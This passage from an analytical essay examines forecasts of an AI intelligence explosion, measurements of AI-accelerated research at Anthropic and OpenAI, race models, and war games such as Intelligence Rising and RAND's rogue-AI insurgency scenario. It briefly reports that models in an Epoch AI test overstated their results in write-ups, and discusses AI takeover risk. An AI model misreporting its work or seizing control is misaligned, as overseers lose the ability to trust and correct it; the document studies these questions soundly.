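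(*r*ₛ + *a* × *r*ₕ) × (1 + *e*) > 1,

where *r*ₛ is the returns to research effort in software and *r*ₕ is the returns in chip design.

If *r*ₛ is 0.75, software can't sustain an explosion by itself. If *r*ₕ is 4 and AI's share of chip research is only 5 percent (*a* = 0.05), the first bracket rises to 0.95, which still isn't enough. If *e* is also 0.1, the total reaches 1.045 and growth becomes explosive. With these values, an explosion requires all three contributions.

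With more sectors, the bracket becomes a matrix. Each entry is the returns to research in one sector multiplied by the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in another sector's technology raises research effort in the first. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how much one round of feedback multiplies a balanced set of improvements, so in the two-sector case it equals the left side of the formula.

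This is one reason why 5 percent automation outside software, the figure in Davidson and colleagues' simulation with a singularity within six years, could make a large difference. In the example, chip research has such high returns that even a small share of AI labour adds 0.2 to the total. Showing that *r* for software is below 1 therefore rules out a purely software-driven explosion, but not one that also involves chips and investment. Models of software alone miss this second possibility. However, the result depends on returns from years when people did the research, and Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI progress. A loop through chips and investment also has to wait for factories, which limits how short each round can become.

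### Assuming a jump

In all of these models, AI improves smoothly from its starting point. Some people think the most important event would be the arrival of a different kind of AI, for which today's measurements would be almost irrelevant. Kokotajlo mentions that a model could include this by giving each year some chance that a new approach changes the trend. With a 3 percent chance each year, the chance of a change within ten years is 26 percent. The modeller also has to choose how large the jump is and how long it takes, and those choices largely determine the result.

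In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked outside AI for evidence about the size of such a change. The central question was how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. Economic history can't settle this, since human brains stayed nearly the same while technology improved, so Yudkowsky also looked at evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet people have built cities and spacecraft. If modest biological changes had such large effects, intelligence may not face steeply diminishing returns. Forethought quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that an explosion might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

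Paul Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Abilities that had mattered little for survival became useful in human ancestors, so progress in them could look sudden even if general intelligence improved steadily. AI companies, by contrast, already try to make their models better at research. People also needed thousands of generations of shared knowledge before they built a spacecraft, so the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't isolate the effect of a better brain. The example is good evidence that small changes in design can eventually have enormous effects, but weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

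In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, argued that a new learning method would cause a jump in AI capabilities. The brain can learn almost any subject and invent new ones, using far less training data than a language model. Byrnes inferred that it does this with a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet discovered. Early AI systems using this method would look unimpressive beside language models, so few people would pay attention to them. Once the method worked properly, it could run on the many chips companies had already bought for language models. Byrnes guessed that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than about 30 person-years of research.

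*AI 2027* gives a radically different picture. If a company has 1,000 researchers, the 118 years in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast amount to 118,000 person-years. Measurements of language models could not settle which figure is closer for a method that doesn't exist yet, because the returns to research effort, the growth of time horizons and the need for large experiments could all be different.

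One reply is that new methods usually start out worse than old ones and take years to refine. ChatGPT, for example, came five years after the transformer appeared in 2017. Byrnes can answer that much of that time went on building large computers and learning to use them, which wouldn't have to happen again. A second reply is that language models may automate much of AI research before anyone finds the new method. They could then find it before people do, and the jump would start from a world that already had very capable AI. The jump would be smaller relative to the best existing systems, but it could also come sooner.

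The rarity of large jumps in the AI Impacts survey is a further reason to give this scenario a fairly low probability, but that is different from leaving it out. Forethought says its simulation ignores, among other things, the possibilities that a radically new approach emerges and that current methods stall soon after full automation. It concludes that the simulation underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

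### Using models that contradict one another

A decision-maker faced with conflicting models could use exploratory modelling, which Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, described in 1993. It is meant for situations in which nobody knows enough to build one trustworthy model. Instead of trying to work out which model is right or averaging their forecasts, the analyst runs many models that contradict one another and looks for conclusions that hold in all of them.

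Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed this idea into robust decision making, a method for choosing policies. The analyst tests each policy in every model, identifies the conditions in which it does badly, then tries to improve it. A common measure of doing badly is regret, the difference between a policy's cost and that of the best policy in the same model. The costs below are invented.

| Policy | Progress slows after automation | Progress accelerates over a year or two | A new kind of AI jumps ahead | Largest regret |
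|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until acceleration is obvious | 0 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Prepare a response and start it when companies report faster research cycles | 10 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Limit the largest training runs now | 50 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Build defences that help at any speed | 15 | 35 | 50 | 25 |

Waiting is the best policy if progress slows but by far the worst if it accelerates. Preparing a response is never the best policy, but it always scores within 20 points of the best. It does worst when a new kind of AI jumps ahead, because a small group outside the leading companies might develop that AI without reporting anything. The analyst could then look for a version of the policy that also covers such groups, or combine the policy with some of the general defences.

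Calculating average costs also requires a probability for each model. If the three models have chances of 70, 25 and 5 percent, preparing a response has an average cost of 15.5 and waiting has one of 19.5. If the chances are 90, 8 and 2 percent, the averages are 12 for preparing and 6.6 for waiting. The best choice therefore depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well, whereas the regrets stay the same. This is a good reason to examine regrets, but probabilities still matter, because adding a far-fetched model in which a sensible policy fails can make that policy look terrible. Someone still has to decide which models are plausible enough to include.

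The losses in such a table are also guesses, so the objection about false precision applies here too. The objection is less serious when the analyst uses the table to find where a policy fails rather than to calculate how good it is.

If the losses from a jump to a new kind of AI were twice as large under every policy, the largest regret from preparing a response would rise from 20 to 40, while the largest regret from general defences would stay at 25. General defences would then rank above preparing a response. The ranking is therefore sensitive to the size of these losses, but in both versions of the table, preparing a response is weak against a jump from somewhere nobody is watching.

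Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share inputs. Forethought's simulation gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median in *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project's newer model gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least that fast. Forethought used interviews from *AI 2027* to estimate its initial speed-up, and Lifland says the newer model follows Davidson's earlier work in how it treats diminishing returns, so the two estimates are not fully independent checks on the older forecast.

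| Approach | Central result | What it takes from human-led research |
|---|---|---|
| Start at full automation | 57% chance of three years' progress in one | Researchers' guesses about speed-ups, and returns measured in computer vision |
| Count milestones | About a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Judgements of how long people would need |
| Add research taste | Each doubling from taste alone takes 20% longer | Differences between researchers, and AI's past pace through the human range |
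| Link sectors | A singularity within six years in one simulation | Returns in each sector, and recent trends in AI progress |
| Assume a jump | Depends on the jump chosen | Comparisons with brains, and the history of inventions |

If human-era returns to research are a poor guide, the first four approaches could all be wrong in the same direction. The fifth could still be right, but it has the least evidence behind it. Testing a policy against several models is therefore more informative when the models rest on different assumptions, even if some are much cruder than others.

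## What has the partial automation of AI research shown so far?

AI companies now give much of their research work to AI but still depend on human researchers, so 2025 and 2026 provide the first data on partly automated AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. It also includes measures of human oversight of the company's AI agents and of how it divides its compute. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most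 were spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer and over $7,000 by the end of August.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct estimate of the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, was based at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

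METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

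When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The evaluators didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence they saw had several plausible interpretations.

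Part of the gain may be a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, scored well above the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that, from public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models in METR's data make that argument hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

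Next year's data should help distinguish these possibilities. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 index points a year, compared with about 15 before. If there was only a jump, the index should rise about 15 points over the next year. It should rise about 25 points on dprkay's slope and about 29 on METR's trend.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026) estimates the increase in labour by working backwards from the pace of progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

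Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each had contributed half of past growth and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. If software had contributed two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's guess for the present increase in labour, or "uplift", is about tenfold.

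Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold. That is surprisingly close, but it isn't strong confirmation. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Thomas Kwa of METR used a more objective figure, which is that Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone.

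Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when progress reaches twice its fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

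### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence is narrower but easier to inspect. In November 2026 its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. He proposed loss as a measure that companies could share when setting safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development.

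The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

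In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

However, the factor of seven comes from comparing the recent rate with an unusually slow period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, though it came almost three years later. In those years, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is between two and three times that.

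gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI researchers. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its staff kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of human research at once, and then used the chips it had accumulated to train larger models. On this account, the steep decline is a backlog clearing, and it should slow once the backlog is gone. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat. That seems fair, since it accounts for both the flat period and the steep one.

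The record may also contain measurement errors. During these years OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for that. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

Broad capability indices show no comparable break. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so a model can get better at reasoning through a long problem without its loss falling. Capability could therefore have risen steadily while loss stayed flat.

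### Compute, new methods or AI labour?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Larger training runs are the simplest alternative explanation to AI labour.

Growth in compute for experiments is a more serious rival explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If research compute stayed the same, tripling the pace would take about 7.4 times the labour. If compute grew by the same factor as labour, each would only have to triple. Labour would then account for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and applying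 that split to METR's 80 percent gives AI labour a 44 percent share. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

The lower share is the relevant one for judging whether a software-driven explosion could happen, because such an explosion has to continue without faster growth in hardware. A historical account could still reasonably credit AI with causing the extra spending on chips.

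The growth in research compute also makes it hard to draw conclusions about bottlenecks. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research input if compute was fixed. If software progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, that example is too pessimistic, unless Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips.

New training methods can speed up progress even when AI does none of the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the time companies introduced reasoning models, used more compute to run models, and did more reinforcement learning. An index based on one benchmark showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, while recent training has focused on other kinds of tasks.

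METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain a further doubling, though continued growth in reinforcement learning might. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1 to 50 percent increases it fiftyfold, but the share can't grow that much again.

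These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What should happen next | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A backlog in pretraining | Loss falls more slowly once companies have used the old ideas | Loss plotted against training compute, with the date of each idea |
| Growth in reinforcement learning | Progress slows when it takes up most of the training budget | The split between types of training |
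| More compute for experiments | The pace follows the supply of chips | Research compute for each year |
| AI labour | The pace keeps rising even if research compute is held steady | Trials in which some teams work without the newest AI |

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would be an easy first step, because OpenAI already has all the numbers it requires.

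### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

A lasting doubling of the pace would not amount to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. That depends on both how large AI's contribution already is and how fast it grows as software improves.

Let *U* be AI's uplift, the factor by which it multiplies the work of *H* human researchers. The standard equation becomes

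growth rate of *A* = (*H* × *U*)^λ / *A*^β.

If *U* jumps to 10 and stays there, progress speeds up at once, then slows as ideas get harder to find. With the same human staff, the pace keeps rising only if each 1 percent improvement in software raises *U* by more than β/λ (or 1/*r*) percent. After full automation, *U* rises in proportion to *A*, so this becomes the familiar condition that *r* must be above 1.

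Chan and colleagues use an *r* of 1.39, which puts the threshold at 0.72 percent. Estimates of coding uplift give a rough idea of how close AI research is to that threshold. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the uplift, *U*, at 2 and thought that *U* − 1 was doubling every five months. If software doubles every 4.5 months, *U* rises by 0.9 × (*U* − 1)/*U* percent for each 1 percent improvement in software.

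| Uplift (*U*) | Rise in *U* for each 1 percent improvement in software |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% |
| 5 | 0.72% |
| 9 | 0.80% |
| Very large | 0.90% |

On these figures, feedback becomes self-sustaining when uplift reaches 5. If *r* is 1.25, uplift has to reach 9, and if *r* is 1.1 or less, uplift never reaches the threshold unless the trend changes. Chan and colleagues similarly judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

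The calculation overstates the strength of the feedback loop because it treats coding as all of research and attributes all of the uplift to software, though some came from extra compute. But other measures of uplift would imply that the threshold has already been crossed. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At that rate, each 1 percent improvement in software would have raised *U* by about 1.7 percent by the end of that period. The result therefore depends as much on the quality of the uplift measurements as on the value of *r*.

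### Giving AI a research problem

Controlled tests avoid the problem of dividing credit between people and AI because the AI works alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models had not seen the human method. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from better research rather than memory.

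In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions on which the original human authors had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic, where people still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. They suggest that AI has so far added much more to the execution of research than to the judgement behind it. But Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems have independently beaten experts on one AI safety problem, and that in some situations they predict better than experts which research ideas will work. So the weakness isn't uniform, and two small sets of tests can't show how long it will last.

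### Can a small loop stand in for a large one?

Researchers would like to observe the whole feedback loop on a small scale, where it would be cheap and safe, but this is difficult because compute, delays and the mix of tasks don't scale down in proportion.

Suppose agents on a small project think for 27 minutes and then run a 3-minute experiment. If they think ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 30 minutes to 5.7, making it about five times faster. On a large project with 30 days of thinking and a 30-day training run, the same improvement cuts the cycle from 60 days to 33, making it only 1.8 times faster. The small project therefore overstates how much a large one would gain from faster thinking. An experimenter could correct for this by delaying the agents' results so that the ratio of thinking to waiting matches that of a large company.

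The difference in the mix of tasks between small and large projects is harder to correct for. Small projects usually have a single score that a program can check within minutes. Large ones also involve choosing what to measure, finding faults in huge computer systems, and deciding which ideas are worth an expensive run, and these tasks include much of the work that is hardest for AI.

Most small projects also don't close the loop, because the tiny language model that an agent improves doesn't then replace the agent. A model small enough to retrain every day is probably too weak to do research, and one that is strong enough takes months to train.

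Small experiments are still useful for measuring individual relationships, such as how quickly extra agents stop helping. A negative result is informative if the small project was easier in every important respect. If agents can't keep improving a system when experiments are quick and every result has a score, there is little reason to expect them to do better when experiments are slow and some results have no score. Success on a small project is weaker evidence, because the delays and difficult judgements come with larger projects.

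### How the forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project has published its dates often enough to show which new information moved them.

| Period | Change in forecast dates | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | Roughly three to five years later | A revised model that expected less help from early AI |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
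| Mid-2026 | Slightly earlier | Coding uplift and company revenue added as evidence |
| November 2026 | Much earlier | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80 percent horizon required for automated coding from three years to one. The second change alone shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or six months. The forecasters then switched their focus from time horizons to coding uplift, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. They also added training time to the model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely even though the predicted start of takeoff moved closer.

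The November revision came after METR published its assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the project's timelines shortened dramatically, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Mowshowitz also warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates substantially.

In mid-2026 the project estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November, Mowshowitz thought the measured acceleration was several months ahead of that scenario. Some forecasts had been too cautious. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although the lowest of its alternative analyses falls below it.

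### Three readings of the acceleration

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel bases this partly on AI having solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Ord has observed that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or find profound new fields. Patel answers that AI solved the problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it even less, because companies want methods that work and don't care about theory for its own sake. Patel also cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

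This is a good argument for expecting AI to find many improvements that people have overlooked. But checking a proof by computer takes little computing power, while testing a training method takes much more, and a method that works in a small run may fail in a large one. Epoch AI's test used the sort of well-defined problem Patel has in mind, and the two models without prior knowledge did badly. Patel's forecast depends on later models doing much better on methods they have never seen.

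Paul Christiano's reading is more alarming. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks very rapid progress is coming very soon and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. In a November lecture in Toronto, Christiano spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years. These views are consistent with his long-held expectation that AI will improve gradually, because a smooth takeoff can still be very short. The evidence from 2026 fits that picture better than one in which AI contributes little to research until a sudden break. But a takeover also requires AI systems that would seize control and people who fail to stop them, and measurements of the pace of research provide little evidence about either. Someone could accept all of METR's estimates and still think the risk is much lower, or reject them and worry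 about takeover for other reasons.

Ramez Naam doubts the measurements, arguing that the gap between benchmark scores and real work is growing. If so, benchmark progress could accelerate without progress on real work doing the same. Suppose the doubling time for benchmark horizons fell from 7 months to 3.6. If the ratio of benchmark horizons to real ones also began doubling every 7.5 months, horizons on real work would still double only about every 7 months. METR's estimate is open to this objection because it covers well-specified tasks.

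The objection is weaker for research at the AI companies than for the economy as a whole, because much of their work is code and experiments with measurable results. OpenAI's loss figures also come from predicting unseen code, not from a benchmark that developers train their models to pass. Naam's argument would be much better supported if benchmark scores kept accelerating through 2027 while the cost of finding a new training method stayed the same.

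## What can race models, war games and scenarios show about behaviour after takeoff?

A forecast of how fast AI will improve doesn't cover what companies, governments and AI systems will do as it improves. People study that behaviour with mathematical models of rival developers, war games in which players take the rivals' roles, and written scenarios. All three methods start from how people and institutions behave now, and a takeoff could change that behaviour as much as it changes the pace of research.

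### Giving up caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

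A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity *e* is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, the teams are close in ability, so cutting precautions can easily decide the race.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost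 balance when

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

with a maximum of 1.

If all teams know each other's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its caution depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. The second team could overtake it only by being less safe by at least Δ. As long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, the second team does better by letting the leader win, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, again capped at 1. In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

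| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ always make the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In such a race, with µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

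More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams lack information. This is only a weak argument against Ord's suggestion that companies report how quickly they can build each new model. Companies could report to a government without telling their rivals, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. The equilibrium also assumes that teams have no agreement to be careful. To check such an agreement, they would need to know a good deal about one another.

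### Where a takeoff would break the model

People run all the teams in this model, and the number of teams never changes. During a takeoff, a stolen copy of a leading AI could let a new team join the race within days, or a government could merge two companies. AI systems would probably do much of the safety work and advise on how much of it to do. They might also have aims of their own, but in the model an AI makes no choices and either works or fails.

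The race also has only one finishing line. In a takeoff, teams would have to decide on precautions again for each new generation of AI, and the risks would accumulate. If each of ten generations independently has a 95 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60 percent. A team might be more careful in the early rounds, because it has the most to lose then, or less careful, because an early lead would help in every later round.

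The third assumption is that capabilities stay fixed while the teams decide how many precautions to take. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the equilibrium by repeatedly making small cuts to their precautions in response to one another. In a takeoff, the lead could change before any team had responded to it. Suppose every team knows that the leader is two months ahead, full precautions take four months, and enmity is 1. The leader then takes half the precautions. If AI halves the time full precautions take, the leader can take all of them. If AI instead helps the second team close half the gap, the leader takes only a quarter. A takeoff could have either effect, and the model doesn't predict which.

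Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses several games about the geopolitical race and looks for possible routes to cooperation. Using several games is an improvement on using one, but the modeller still has to specify who the players are and what they want. The comparisons between cases probably carry over best from such models. For example, rivals who can accept one another's success have less reason to take risks, whether the race lasts ten years or ten weeks. The percentages in the table, however, depend on setting µ to 1, and nobody knows how to measure µ.

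### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

War games let people supply the aims and choices that a modeller would otherwise have to assume. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from running the game Intelligence Rising 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours in total.

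Most games had eight to twelve players, split into teams that acted for the American and Chinese governments and for large technology companies from the two countries. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart, without knowing what the other teams are choosing. It can keep its policy actions or its research secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its military, cyber and political strength, and sometimes rolling dice. The chart ends in "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such an AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

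In the war games, companies and governments from the same country repeatedly formed blocs, and teams repeatedly stole research from one another. A theft late in the game could wipe out a lead that had taken hours to build. Governments tended to react to problems that AI had already caused and rarely prepared for the next ones. When one bloc was about to win, the other often attacked it. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly, at least one of them usually cheated.

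Several teams often reached the final technology on the last turn. Each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If three teams each have a 70 percent chance of being safe, there is a 34 percent chance that all three will be safe. The race model leaves this danger out because only its winner can cause a disaster.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the final technology the option of waiting. No team ever delayed at that point because of an imminent safety concern, even though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. Teams did sometimes pause earlier, before the final technology was within reach, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that those games often went better.

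If all 43 games had reached that decision, a standard calculation would put the true rate of delay below about 7 percent for similar players in the same game. It is harder to tell whether the result applies outside the game. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its only chance to win, but a real company would still exist after waiting, and its executives could die in the disaster if it went ahead.

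Other patterns also come partly from the design. The designers chose to have companies race ahead unless governments act early, so we learn little from seeing governments fall behind. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but most of them were European or American and were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. Their portrayals are evidence of how educated Westerners imagine the Chinese government.

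Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions, and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly compared notes, so their impressions aren't independent. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also includes start-ups only as outside shocks, although small companies turned out to produce much of the leading AI.

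The two-year turns in Intelligence Rising also make it hard to study takeoff. The central estimates behind *AI 2027* put the time from superhuman coding to superintelligence at a little over ten months. That is less than half a turn, in which a government would get two policy actions at most. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that politics would still look familiar at the end. This makes the game playable, but it also means that governments hardly change while AI changes enormously.

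### A crisis in two hours

Two other series of exercises cover a short crisis in more detail. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*. Players take the roles of company leaders and governments, and one usually plays the AI systems, so the AI is a participant with aims.

In RAND's series of games, Infinite Potential, nobody plays the AI, whose behaviour is part of a prepared story. Ten to sixteen people, often current or former officials, spend two hours playing advisers to the American president. The series began in 2025 and has continued into 2026. Girven, who helps to run it, reported 52 sessions across nine scenarios at one point and describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction.

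*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

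If the players blamed China, they advised preparing for a confrontation around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they advised seeking China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so an early mistake about the culprit might have ruled out the right response. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications.

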